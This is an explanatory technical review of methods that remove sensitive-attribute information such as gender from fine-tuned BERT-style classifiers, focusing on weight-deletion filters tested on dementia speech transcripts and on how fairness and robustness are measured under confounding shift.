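# Removing sensitive-attribute information from fine-tuned transformers: deleting parameters compared with other debiasing methods

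## How a fine-tuned model comes to rely on a sensitive attribute, and how removal is measured

Many programs that sort text into categories use a transformer, a kind of neural network. Developers first train it on a large general collection of text (pretraining) and then on labelled examples of one task (fine-tuning). During fine-tuning, the model can also learn to rely on characteristics of the people who produced the text. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a transformer to detect dementia from transcripts of speech. If most of the dementia transcripts in the training set come from women, the model can lower its training error by using features of women's speech to predict dementia, and it will then flag too many healthy women. Gender is a sensitive attribute in this example, meaning a property of a person, like age or race, on which the prediction should not depend. Papers also call it a protected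 attribute or, when it influences both the text and the label, a confounder.

Researchers remove the attribute in four main ways. The most direct is deleting parameters, which means finding the numbers inside the fine-tuned network that respond most to the attribute and setting them to zero. Adversarial training happens during fine-tuning, and trains the model both to do its task and to prevent a second network from predicting the attribute. Modular methods attach a small trained add-on that removes information about the attribute. Concept erasure transforms the vector that the model computes for each text so that a classifier can no longer predict the attribute from it.

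Deletion assumes that the parameters encoding gender are different from those used to detect dementia, which may be false. Adversarial training and erasure hide the attribute, but researchers disagree about whether hiding it makes decisions fairer. Every method removes something from the model, so it matters which one reduces accuracy the least.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a transformer

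The models discussed here are mostly encoders, transformers that turn text into vectors without generating new text. They are smaller and older in design than the chatbots of 2026, but they are still heavily used. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes them as the workhorse of production language processing, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) recommends them where the input is bounded and the output is a label. The standard example is Google's *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), whose base version has 110 million parameters.

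BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds a vector of 768 numbers for every vocabulary entry, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through twelve layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step.

Attention lets each token draw on the others. In the design of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with every token's key, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

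$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. BERT does this twelve times in parallel in each layer, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, combines the results. The feed-forward step treats each token separately. $W_1$ expands its vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, a simple nonlinear function follows (the original design sets negative numbers to zero), and $W_2$ brings the result back to 768. Each step adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so whatever the embeddings carry about a speaker's wording has a fairly direct path to the top.

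BERT classifies a text using the final vector of a special marker at the front of every input. This vector is called the representation. A classification head, a small matrix with one row per label, turns the representation into a score for each label and then into probabilities.

The embedding matrix has 30,000 × 768 parameters, or about 23 million. Each layer has about 2.4 million in its four attention matrices and 4.7 million in its two feed-forward matrices, or 85 million over twelve layers. The classification head for a two-label task has 1,536. In *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) track these eight kinds of matrix when they look for gender information in a dementia classifier.

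Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained values, adds a new head with 1,536 weights, and adjusts all 110 million parameters. Training reduces only the error on the task label, so nothing penalises the use of gender or assigns gender and dementia to separate sets of parameters.

### Why the model picks up the attribute

A fine-tuned model can come to rely on a sensitive attribute only if the attribute shows in the wording and correlates with the label in the training data. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) gives pronoun use as an example of wording that can reveal an attribute. If men and women use pronouns differently, and one gender has more positive labels, then pronouns predict the label even though they carry no information about the condition itself. Fine-tuning can also amplify associations from pretraining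 and carry them into the predictions, which *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) lists as a source of bias.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, put the mechanism into a formula. Take the parts of a text that do not vary with the label itself, and call them $X^\perp$. Call the label $Y$ and the attribute $Z$. For an attribute with two values, a model's prediction from those parts is

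$$P(Y\mid X^\perp)=\sum_z P(Y\mid Z=z)\,P(Z=z\mid X^\perp)$$

The first factor is the rate of positive labels in a group, and the second is the probability, guessed from the wording, that the speaker belongs to that group. Suppose 75% of the women and 25% of the men in the training set have dementia, and the incidental wording of a transcript makes it 90% likely that the speaker is a woman. The wording alone then gives a dementia probability of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, which is a good estimate on the training data. If the model is later used on a population where the two rates are swapped, the correct probability for the same wording is 0.30, but the model will still produce 0.70. The error comes from the dementia rates it learned for each gender, since its guess at the speaker's gender is as good as before.

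In experiments by Tan and colleagues, stopping training earlier would not have avoided this problem. They trained classifiers on three datasets that each mix two sources of text, with positive labels about four times as common in one source as in the other, and tracked accuracy in the worst-served group throughout training. On test data with the same imbalance, this accuracy was high from early on. On test data with the imbalance reversed, it rose slowly or even fell, and it was always much lower. It ended at 0.83 for detecting drug abuse in clinical notes, 0.51 for detecting hate speech and 0.37 for predicting death in hospital, where random guessing between the two labels would give about 0.5. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern when the attribute was sex or race instead of the source of the text. They created the strong imbalance themselves, so the results are evidence about what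 training does when a shortcut is available, and much less about how often one is.

### Confounding shift and the ratio α

A model that uses a sensitive attribute loses little accuracy as long as the link between attribute and label stays the same, but it can lose much more when that link changes. Landeiro and Culotta (2018) named this change confounding shift in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, which builds on their 2016 paper *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*. Confounding shift requires that the attribute influence both the text and the label, and that the probability of the label given the attribute differ between the training data and the test data. Their example is a classifier that predicts from tweets whether someone smokes. In its training data, 90% of the women and 50% of the men smoke, so it associates words that women use with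 smoking. Among new users, only 10% of the women smoke, and the classifier wrongly flags women as smokers.

Shifts of this kind arise in several ways. A small training set can show a correlation by chance, or the world can change. Landeiro and Culotta trained classifiers to tell Liberal from Conservative members of the Canadian parliament by their speeches, and the governing party changed between the two parliaments they studied. Every Liberal sat on the government side in the first parliament and every Conservative did in the second, so any cue learned from the first that a speaker was in government pointed to the wrong party in the second. The way people collect data can also create a correlation. In the clinical notes that Ding and colleagues used, 41.1% from one source and 19.8% from the other mentioned drug abuse. They attribute the gap to how each site's notes were sampled, not to how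 common drug abuse was there.

To study the effect in degrees, Ding and colleagues introduced a single number for each data set, the ratio of the two groups' rates:

$$\alpha=\frac{P(\text{label}\mid\text{group 1})}{P(\text{label}\mid\text{group 2})}$$

An α of 1 means the label is equally common in both groups. Experimenters set α by choosing which examples to include, without altering any label, and they hold constant the overall shares of positive labels and of each group. A fall in performance therefore cannot come from having more patients, or more women, in the test data.

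In the dementia case, if half of the people are women and half of all people have dementia, the dementia rates for women and men add up to 100%. The rate is then α/(1+α) for women and 1/(1+α) for men. With α = 3 in the training data, 75% of the women and 25% of the men have dementia. A model that uses only gender, predicting dementia for every woman and no dementia for every man, therefore has a training accuracy of 75%. On test data with α = 1/3, where 25% of the women and 75% of the men have dementia, its accuracy is 25%.

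| α in training | Women with dementia | Men with dementia | Gender-only accuracy in training | Gender-only accuracy at 1/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% | 83% | 17% |

A real model uses signs of dementia as well as gender, so it gains less from the gender shortcut and loses less when the shortcut fails. The table shows the upper limits of that gain and loss.

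Sheng and colleagues train at one α and test at its reciprocal, and they acknowledge that the choice of the reciprocal is arbitrary. This is also a severe test, because their two original collections of transcripts are only mildly imbalanced. In one, 126 of 183 women and 66 of 107 men have dementia, which makes α about 1.1. In the other, 103 of 323 transcripts from women and 29 of 71 from men are from people with dementia, which makes α about 0.8. An experiment at α = 3 or 5 is therefore a stress test, and its results do not estimate the harm that a model trained on the original collections would do.

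Testing at a range of α values is more informative than testing at one. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) measures robustness as the slope of a line relating performance to the logarithm of the test α. The logarithm puts α = 3 and α = 1/3 at equal distances on either side of zero. A slope of zero means that the shift does not affect performance. In one of the paper's settings, averaging predictions over both values of the attribute reduced the slope from 0.035 to 0.005. The slope needs to be reported with a measure of prediction quality, because a model that guesses at random also has a slope of zero.

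### Measuring the task and the gaps between groups

Take a test set of 100 women and 100 men, with dementia in half of each group, so that α = 1. A model that leans somewhat on gender might produce this (the numbers are invented):

| | Women with dementia | Healthy women | Men with dementia | Healthy men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 15 | 35 | 5 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 35 | 15 | 45 |

Accuracy is 80% for both women (45 + 35 correct) and men (35 + 45). However, the model makes different kinds of errors for each group, which accuracy alone doesn't show. It flags 15 of 50 healthy women and 5 of 50 healthy men, so the false positive rates are 30% and 10%. The difference, 0.20, is the false positive gap, written ΔFPR. The model also misses 15 of the men who have dementia, but only 5 of the women who do.

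The parity gap, written ΔSP, compares the average prediction for each group and ignores the true label. In the example, the model flags 60 women and 40 men, a gap of 0.20. Sheng and colleagues compute the gap from the model's output probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions, and they use a test set with α = 1. This restriction is necessary because a parity gap is poor evidence of whether a model misuses gender when the true rates differ between groups. If the test set changes to α = 3 and the error rates stay the same, the model flags 75% of the women and 25% of the men. The parity gap rises to 0.50, while the false positive gap stays at 0.20. A perfect classifier would also have a parity gap of 0.50, because three quarters of the women and one quarter of the men in that test set have dementia.

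Equalized odds is a criterion that allows for such differences. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define it as independence between the prediction and the attribute once the true label is fixed. For a prediction $\hat{Y}$ with two values and an attribute $A$ with two groups, this means

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0,Y=y)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1,Y=y)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

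The criterion requires equal false positive rates when y = 0 and, when y = 1, that the model catch the same share of true cases in each group. The example fails both requirements, with false positive rates of 30% and 10% and true positive rates of 90% and 70%. A study that reports only ΔFPR covers half of the criterion, and a method could in principle close that gap by shifting its errors to people who have the condition.

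Equalized odds also connects fairness with robustness. Tan and colleagues start from a different aim, a model whose predictions would stay the same if the attribute behind a text were changed. They prove that, given certain causal assumptions, such a model keeps its error rate under confounding shift. On observable data, the model must satisfy equalized odds, meaning that its predictions are independent of the attribute given the label.

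For performance on the task itself, the usual measure in these experiments is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and recall is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. In the example both are 80 out of 100. That is one point on the curve. A model outputs probabilities, and lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall and generally lowers precision, so moving the threshold across its whole range traces the curve. The best possible area is 1. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write it as

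$$\text{AUPRC}=1-P(y=0)\;\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score}>t)}\right]$$

where $t$ runs over the scores of the true positive cases. If a model scores people at random, its false positive rate at any threshold equals the share of everyone it flags. The fraction is then 1, and AUPRC equals the share of positive cases. On a test set that is half dementia, therefore, 0.5 is worthless and 0.8 is a good deal less impressive than it looks.

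AUPRC can favour the group with more positive labels, because the denominator in its formula gives more weight to false positives with high scores, and high scores are more common in that group. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% had the condition, and repeatedly made whichever change to the scores most improved AUPRC. The first group gained far more, and in one version of the experiment the ranking of people within the second group got worse. When they chose changes by AUROC, which weights all false positives equally, both groups improved together. The effect is proved for extreme differences in rates, but results were mixed on real data with milder differences. Still, Sheng and colleagues choose which version of each model to keep by its AUPRC on validation data with the same skew as the training data. At α = 3 or more, that choice may favour the group with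 more dementia before any debiasing begins.

### Leakage and the probe

All the measures so far use a model's predictions. Leakage measures how well another classifier, called a probe, can recover the attribute from the model's representations. Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, freeze the fine-tuned model, feed its representations to a new two-layer network, and train that network to predict the attribute. They train five probes for each model and report the most successful. It is better to err in this direction, since a weak probe would make any model appear free of the attribute.

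The probe's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each group. Ordinary accuracy is misleading when one group is much larger than the others. In the interview transcripts that Sheng and colleagues used, 323 of 394 come from women, so a probe that always answers "woman" is right 82% of the time without having learned anything. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 100% and 0%, which is the same as chance for two groups. For five age groups, chance is 20%.

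Ordinary fine-tuning leaves a good deal of leakage by this measure. Hauzenberger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict occupations from short biographies, and the probe recovered gender with a balanced accuracy of 67.2% even though names, pronouns and other indications of gender had been removed from the text. In a model that classifies abusive tweets, the probe distinguished African American from White American dialect with 93.0% accuracy. A third model was trained only to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, a task with no obvious connection to who is writing, yet the probe identified the author's gender with 70.4% accuracy and the author's age group, out of five, with 53.6%.

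The probe and the classification head use the same vector differently. The head takes one weighted sum of its 768 numbers for each label. A two-layer probe can detect patterns that those sums ignore, so a model may leak gender without using it, and low leakage need not go with a small false positive gap. Li and colleagues call bias in a model's representations intrinsic and bias in its outputs on a task extrinsic. Hauzenberger and colleagues call their standard fairness through blindness, and leave the effect of their method on other kinds of fairness to later work.

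## Deleting the weights that change most: the Confounder Filter and its successors

The Confounder Filter and its successors find the weights that carry a sensitive attribute by training the model to predict that attribute and recording how far each weight moves. They then delete the weights that moved most.

The method's appeal is largely practical. Sheng and colleagues stress that it needs only ordinary fine-tuning, with no extra term in the training objective and no extra module in the network. A clinic that can already fine-tune BERT to detect dementia runs the same code again with gender as the label. It can also adjust the strength of the correction after training. Once it has ranked the weights by how much they changed, it can zero 2% of them, check the effect, and then try 10%, whereas a method that sets the strength in its training objective needs a new run for each setting. The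 finished model has the same architecture as before and needs no gender labels when it is used.

Supporters also argue that deletion targets the bias at its source. Much of the earlier work on debiasing dealt with associations learned in pretraining. But a dementia classifier learns to link gender with dementia during fine-tuning, so it seems natural to look for that link among the weights that fine-tuning changes.

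These methods assume that the weights that change most while a model learns to predict gender are also the weights through which gender affects the dementia prediction. They also assume that the model can detect dementia without those weights.

### The Confounder Filter

Wang, Wu and Xing (2018), in *Removing Confounding Factors Associated Weights in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the Confounder Filter for medical scans and brain-wave recordings. They split a network into two parts. A representation learner $g$, with parameters $\theta$, turns the input into a vector, and a classifier $f$, with parameters $\phi$, turns the vector into a prediction. The procedure has four steps:

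1. Train both parts on the task label in the usual way, which gives $\hat\theta$ and $\hat\phi$.
2. Hold $\hat\theta$ fixed and continue training the classifier alone, now with the attribute as the label.
3. For each classifier weight $\phi_i$, average the absolute size of its updates over the $n$ steps of this second training:

$$\pi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|\Delta\phi_{i,t}|$$

4. Return to the classifier from step 1 and zero every weight whose average is above a threshold $\tau$:

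$$\hat\phi'_i=\begin{cases}\hat\phi_i & \text{if }\pi_i\le\tau\\ 0 & \text{if }\pi_i>\tau\end{cases}$$

A mask is the list of weights to delete. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that the method deletes between 20% and 25% of the classifier's weights.

Suppose the classifier's four weights are 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 after training on the task. During training on the attribute, their average updates are 0.01, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01. Deleting the 25% of weights with the largest updates sets the second weight to zero, leaving 0.8, 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Training on the attribute is used only to rank the weights, and the final weights it produces are discarded.

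Step 3 averages absolute values, so a weight's score reflects the size of its changes but not how far it ends up from its starting value. A weight that moves by +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1 scores 0.1 even though it finishes where it started, while one that moves by +0.05 four times finishes 0.2 away and scores only 0.05. The filter would delete the oscillating weight before the one that shifted steadily toward predicting the attribute.

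The task labels and the attribute labels can come from different people. For example, a clinic could train on dementia transcripts with no record of gender and take its gender labels from another collection of speech. Wang and colleagues came close to this with lung scans. Their confounder was contrast material, which makes tissue stand out in a scan, and they took the contrast labels from a separate file of 475 scan series. However, the patients overlapped because that file was a processed version of one of their training collections.

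Wang and colleagues worked with the networks of the time, mostly convolutional networks for images, and reported small gains in accuracy. Accuracy rose from 0.9477 to 0.9565 for a network that outlines the right ventricle of the heart when they filtered out the patient's identity. It rose from 73.3% to 75.0% for a network that uses brain waves to judge whether a video confuses a student. All five networks for detecting lung cancer improved. In a similar experiment on brain tumours, most networks improved, but one, VGG19, got worse.

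These results are weak evidence that the filter removed the confounders. Wang and colleagues measured only accuracy, and did not measure error gaps between groups or probe for the attribute. In the lung experiment, both the training and test sets took healthy lungs from one collection and diseased lungs from another, which they describe as contrast-enhanced. A network that treated contrast as a sign of cancer would have scored well on that test. Removing this shortcut should have lowered accuracy or left it unchanged, but accuracy rose, so the gain probably has another cause, such as less overfitting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar flaw in the brain experiment, where the healthy and tumour images came from different types of scanner. They plotted the updates of only eight weights in the top layer as evidence that the task and the confounder use different weights.

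### From the classification head to the whole transformer

If the original filter can change only BERT's classification head, it can modify 1,536 of the model's 110 million weights, and the representation that enters the head stays unchanged. Sheng and colleagues suspected that this would miss most of the weights associated with gender, and they developed two methods that can also change weights below the head.

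The Extended Confounding Filter starts with a BERT model already fine-tuned to detect dementia. It trains this model on gender in fourteen versions, first updating only the head, then the head and layer 12, then layer 11 as well, and so on down to the token embeddings. For each version, it normalises the weight changes within each matrix and scores the weights as Wang and colleagues did. It then returns to the dementia model as it was before the gender training and zeroes the top-scoring 15% of weights in every matrix trained in that version.

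Deleting 15% of the head's weights removes about 230. Each transformer layer has roughly 7.1 million weights in the tracked matrices, so including another layer deletes about 1.1 million more, or 1% of the model. The ablation ratio, the share of the model's weights set to zero, is about 12% with all twelve layers included and reaches 15% when the embeddings are added.

When each matrix has its own threshold, even a matrix that has nothing to do with gender loses 15% of its entries, because some of its weights always rank highest within it. The Dual Filter avoids this by ranking weights across the whole network. Sheng and colleagues also change the starting point by fine-tuning two copies of the pretrained model, one on dementia and the other on gender. They list the k% of weights that changed most in each copy, leaving out the classification heads, which are learning different tasks. They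 then combine the two lists into a mask and apply it to the dementia model.

Suppose a model has ten weights, and k is 40. The four that changed most for dementia are {1, 2, 3, 4} and the four that changed most for gender are {3, 4, 5, 6}. There are three possible masks:

| Mask | How to form it | Weights set to zero | Ablation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | On both lists | {3, 4} | 20% |
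| Difference | On the gender list only | {5, 6} | 20% |
| Union | Intersection plus difference | {3, 4, 5, 6} | 40% |

The union mask is simply the gender list. Weights 1 and 2, which changed a lot for dementia alone, survive under every mask.

The difference mask is the safer choice because it keeps every weight that changed a lot for dementia. The intersection mask seems riskier, but it deletes weights that changed a lot for both dementia and gender, which are more plausible places for the two to have become linked. A weight that hardly changed when the model learned to detect dementia may have little to do with how that model came to use gender. Sheng and colleagues leave the choice to the user, depending on the dataset and the task.

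The Dual Filter also takes much less compute because it needs only two fine-tuning runs, while the Extended Confounding Filter needs one for dementia and up to fourteen for gender. Both methods can handle an attribute with more than two values if a classifier with more classes replaces the gender classifier, but Sheng and colleagues tested only two values.

### The dementia experiments

Sheng and colleagues tested the two filters on BERT-base with two collections of transcripts. They used the last transcript from each of 290 people in DementiaBank's Pittsburgh Corpus, which contains descriptions of a standard drawing, the Cookie Theft picture. They also used 394 transcripts from 70 people in the Carolinas Conversation Collection, which consists of interviews about health and daily life.

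Sheng and colleagues first checked whether an ordinary fine-tuned BERT performs differently for women and men. In DementiaBank, AUPRC differed by 0.055 between the two groups, and by 0.068 after they balanced the data. In the Carolinas collection, it differed by 0.152 before balancing and 0.102 after. All four differences were statistically significant over five-fold cross-validation with three repeats. The researchers take these differences as proof of confounding by gender, but a model that made no use of gender could also show them if dementia were harder to detect in one group's speech.

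In the main experiments, Sheng and colleagues created confounding deliberately. They drew training sets in which α, the ratio of the dementia rate among women to that among men, was 0.2, 0.33, 1, 3 or 5, and tested each model on a set with the reciprocal α. Each configuration had 480 training, 120 validation and 150 test examples.

They trained the gender models only on healthy speakers, which is a sensible precaution. If most of the men in a training set have dementia, a model could learn to recognise men by their symptoms, and the weights that changed would then reflect dementia as well as gender. The drawback is that at α = 0.2, the training set has five healthy women for every healthy man. If the gender model trains on those examples, it can be right 83% of the time by always predicting "woman", so training does less to make it learn how men and women differ.

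The effect of the Extended Confounding Filter depended on how far down the network it deleted weights. Masking only the head, as in the original filter, did not reduce the confounding enough. Deleting gender-associated weights from the upper layers left AUPRC about the same, and in some cases raised it. Performance fell substantially only once the deletion reached the lower layers, and removing even a small fraction of the token embedding weights changed it drastically. When Sheng and colleagues masked 25% or 35% of each matrix instead of 15%, AUPRC fell sharply after only a few layers had been masked. At 5%, the false positive gap still narrowed considerably in some configurations, which suggests that the best percentage varies with the dataset and the set-up.

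In this design, a successful correction should raise AUPRC. The test data reverse the relation between gender and dementia, so a model that stops relying on gender should rank people better. The cases where deletion improved performance are therefore some of the more encouraging evidence in the study, though Sheng and colleagues treat them mainly as a pattern to investigate.

At similar ablation ratios, the Dual Filter's intersection and difference masks preserved AUPRC better than the Extended Confounding Filter, while its union mask did about as well or slightly worse. All three masks reduced the false positive gap and, on a balanced test set, the parity gap. In a comparison at α = 3 that also included two adapter methods, the difference mask gave the best trade-off on DementiaBank, and the Extended Confounding Filter gave the best trade-off on the Carolinas collection.

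Sheng and colleagues conclude from the union mask's weaker result that deleting gender weights without considering whether they also matter for dementia is harmful. But comparing the masks at equal ablation ratios does not isolate that factor. Deleting 10% of the weights with the union mask means taking the top 10% of the gender list. Deleting 10% with the intersection mask requires longer lists, because the two lists overlap only partly. If the lists were unrelated, k would have to be about 32, since 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 0.10. They probably overlap more than that, so k would be smaller, but it must still exceed 10. The intersection mask therefore includes many weights that changed only moderately, and this alone might explain why it does less damage.

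The most striking result was on DementiaBank at α = 0.2, where deleting 10% of the weights with the intersection mask reduced the false positive gap from 0.22 to 0.03 and AUPRC from 0.82 to 0.80. The preprint by Sheng and colleagues gives the starting values as 0.23 and 0.83. If the result is sound, the filter removed most of the gap with little loss of AUPRC.

This result also casts doubt on the method's central assumption, that the weights that change most during training are the ones that matter most for the task. The intersection mask deletes weights that were among the most changed by dementia training, yet the model lost almost none of its ability to detect dementia. Evidently a weight can change a lot during training without being needed for the task. This may be partly because Sheng and colleagues used AdamW, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own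 gradients, so a weight with little influence on the error can change about as much as one with a large influence. If large changes are a poor guide to which weights matter for dementia, they may be a poor guide for gender too. Sheng and colleagues instead interpret the result as a sign that the same weights serve both dementia and gender.

### How many people are behind the numbers

At α = 0.2 in training, the test set has α = 5. The sizes of the sets and the dementia rates determine how many examples of each kind the experiment needs:

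| | People in DementiaBank | Training examples | Validation examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with dementia | 126 | 40 | 10 | about 62 |
| Healthy women | 57 | 200 | 50 | about 12 |
| Men with dementia | 66 | 200 | 50 | about 12 |
| Healthy men | 41 | 40 | 10 | about 62 |

Only about 12 of the test examples are healthy women, so one more error changes their false positive rate by about 8 percentage points. If their true rate is 30%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 13 points. A fall in the gap from 0.22 to 0.03 could come from changed predictions for just two or three women. Using the same test set before and after the deletion cancels some of this noise, but with so few people a large change can still be due to chance.

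Averaging over many random draws would help, and Sheng and colleagues may have done so. But they describe repeats only for their initial comparison of women and men, and they give no margin of error for the gaps of 0.22 and 0.03. Even with many repeats, every draw would come from the same 57 healthy women and 41 healthy men.

The table also shows why duplicates are unavoidable. The three sets together require 750 examples, but the data come from only 290 people. The training set requires 200 healthy women, and the data include only 57. The test set requires about 62 healthy men, and the data include only 41, so some men appear in it more than once. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge a significant number of duplicates and say the findings need to be replicated on larger datasets.

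If all copies of a transcript are in the same split, the test set is just less informative than its size suggests. If copies appear in both training and test data, a model can get the right answer by memorising the transcript, and AUPRC will overstate its ability to detect dementia in new people. A similar problem could affect the Carolinas collection even without duplicates, since each person contributed between five and six transcripts on average, and a model may recognise a speaker's life story. Sheng and colleagues do not describe a safeguard against either problem. The later toolkit by Tan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the dementia study, keeps each person's data in one split to avoid such overlap.

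The experiment also does not establish that a user could find a good ablation ratio, k. Sheng and colleagues tried every whole number for k from 0 to 60, with three masks and five values of α, and they highlight a setting with a good trade-off. However, they ran this sweep on test data with the reversed correlation. A clinic would have to choose k before seeing its future patients, using validation data that probably share the skew of its training data.

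### Why the gap might shrink without the model becoming fairer

Calculating a false positive rate normally requires a threshold for flagging people, but Sheng and colleagues give none. They define the rate as a conditional probability of a dementia prediction, then describe it as the model's predicted probability of dementia among healthy people. If the second description is accurate, the gap might be a difference between average predicted probabilities.

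This matters because the averages can move closer together while the model relies on gender as much as before when it ranks people. At α = 0.2 most men in the training set have dementia, so the model should overestimate dementia in men. Suppose it gives healthy men an average probability of 0.40 and healthy women 0.18, a gap of 0.22. Now suppose that deleting weights shrinks every prediction's distance from 0.5 to one seventh of what it was. The averages become about 0.49 and 0.45, and the gap falls to about 0.03. The order in which the model ranks people has not changed, so AUPRC, which depends only on that order, stays the same.

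Counting people above a fixed threshold does not remove the problem. If the deletion pushes nearly all predictions below 0.5, the model flags almost nobody, so both false positive rates approach zero and the gap again disappears while AUPRC stays the same. Measuring the share of true dementia cases the model still detects in each group would reveal this failure, and recalibrating the model after deletion would give a fairer comparison.

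The result at α = 0.2 fits this explanation well. If the model had stopped favouring men in its ranking, its AUPRC on the reversed test data should have risen, but it fell by 0.02. The deletion may have damaged dementia detection enough to offset the gain, or the predictions may have become more alike. The published figures do not show which happened. The parity gap cannot show this either, because it compares output probabilities.

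Earlier work on pretrained models gives another reason to be wary of a shrinking gap. In *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, Joniak and Aizawa (2022) removed blocks of BERT's attention weights while training it to reduce gender bias. The original BERT scored 62.8 on a stereotype measure where 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences, and it averaged 79.3 on the standard GLUE language tasks. One pruned model scored 49.5 on stereotypes, but its GLUE average was only 64.9, and its score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 58.6 to 2.7, close to guessing. Across the models they tested, the better a model performed, the more bias it had. A model that has lost much of its grasp of language will not prefer stereotyped sentences, so a stereotype score near 50 is not enough to show that debiasing succeeded.

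To help distinguish targeted removal from general damage, one could zero the same number of randomly chosen weights, ideally matching the number in each matrix, and measure the same gaps. If random deletion also narrows the gap from 0.22 to 0.03, the gender ranking contributes nothing. Sheng and colleagues report no random-deletion control and do not train a probe to check whether the representations still reveal gender.

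The outcome of that control is hard to predict. *Bias A-head?* (2023) describes a comparable test on attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step. Switching off the heads with the highest bias scores reduced a pretrained model's bias, while switching off random heads increased it. A similar result for single weights in the dementia model would considerably strengthen the case for the Dual Filter.

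### Setting a weight to zero or back to its pretrained value

Deleting a weight removes more than fine-tuning added. Suppose a weight is 0.040 after pretraining and 0.042 after fine-tuning. Setting it to zero removes both the 0.002 from fine-tuning and the 0.040 from pretraining, which may support grammar, vocabulary or anything else learned in pretraining. Resetting it to 0.040 would remove only the contribution of fine-tuning.

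The example is invented, but the size of the change is realistic. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) measured how far BERT's weights move during fine-tuning on the GLUE tasks. When the task was to judge whether sentences are grammatical, 80% of the weights changed by less than about 0.002 in either direction. For other tasks, that limit ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.003.

The same work compared the two kinds of removal, although its aim was to merge models, not debias them. Resetting a random 90% of the weights to their pretrained values, and multiplying the remaining changes by ten to compensate, reduced performance only slightly in both BERT and larger text-generating models. Setting whole weights to zero did far more damage. Removing 10% of the weights of WizardLM, a chat model with 13 billion parameters, lowered its score on a test of following instructions from 67.20 to 8.56. A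 mathematics model from the same family dropped from 64.22% to 0.38% on school-level problems. Removing whole weights also made BERT worse, but it was less sensitive than the larger models. The Dual Filter's small loss at 10% may therefore be partly due to the choice of BERT, and it would be risky to assume that the method also works on generative models, even though Sheng and colleagues describe it as applicable to any transformer.

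This weakens the claim that deletion directly targets what fine-tuning added. The claim is weakest for the difference mask, which by construction selects weights that dementia training changed comparatively little, so most of what it removes from the dementia model was there before fine-tuning.

Resetting the selected weights to their pretrained values may not work better than zeroing them, however. If a model can lose 90% of its fine-tuning changes and still do its task, resetting 10% of them might also leave its reliance on gender intact. The pretrained weights also carry information about gender that the fine-tuned model can use, and zeroing some of them may work because it destroys that information. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Sheng and colleagues tried resetting the selected weights, although it would take no further training.

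### Subtracting a direction, or rebalancing the data

Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Interact*, pursue a related idea without deleting anything. They leave the transformer unchanged and train a soft prompt, a sequence of 100 vectors placed in front of the text. Training on the task changes the prompt from its initial value $P_0$ by an amount $\tau_t$. From that point they train on the attribute and obtain a second change, $\tau_c$. The corrected prompt is

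$$P_{\text{debias}}=P_0+\tau_t+\lambda\,\tau_c$$

A negative λ subtracts the attribute's direction, and its size sets the strength of the correction after training, much as k does in the Dual Filter. They handle the attribute with a linear approximation of the model, in which small changes to the prompt have proportional effects on the output. The approximation makes it easier to subtract one change without disturbing the other, but it learns tasks less well, so they train the task prompt on the full model.

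They tested the method with GPT-2, a generative model from 2019, on five datasets, and compared it with two simpler ways of combining prompts. With training data at α = 0.2, the method had the highest AUPRC on reversed test data for four of the five datasets. On a large collection of online comments, it scored 0.788, against 0.534 and 0.536 for the other two. With training data at α = 5, one of the simpler ways did slightly better than the method on three datasets.

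These experiments address some of the objections to the dementia study. Every result is an average over five random seeds, and λ is chosen by the worst-performing group's AUPRC on validation data with the same skew as the training data. Results can vary widely between seeds. On clinical notes about drug abuse, at α = 5, the method had a mean AUPRC of 0.654 with a standard deviation of 0.200. Prompts for GPT-2 may well be less stable than a fine-tuned BERT, but a difference of 0.02 between two dementia models means little without measuring how much their results vary between runs.

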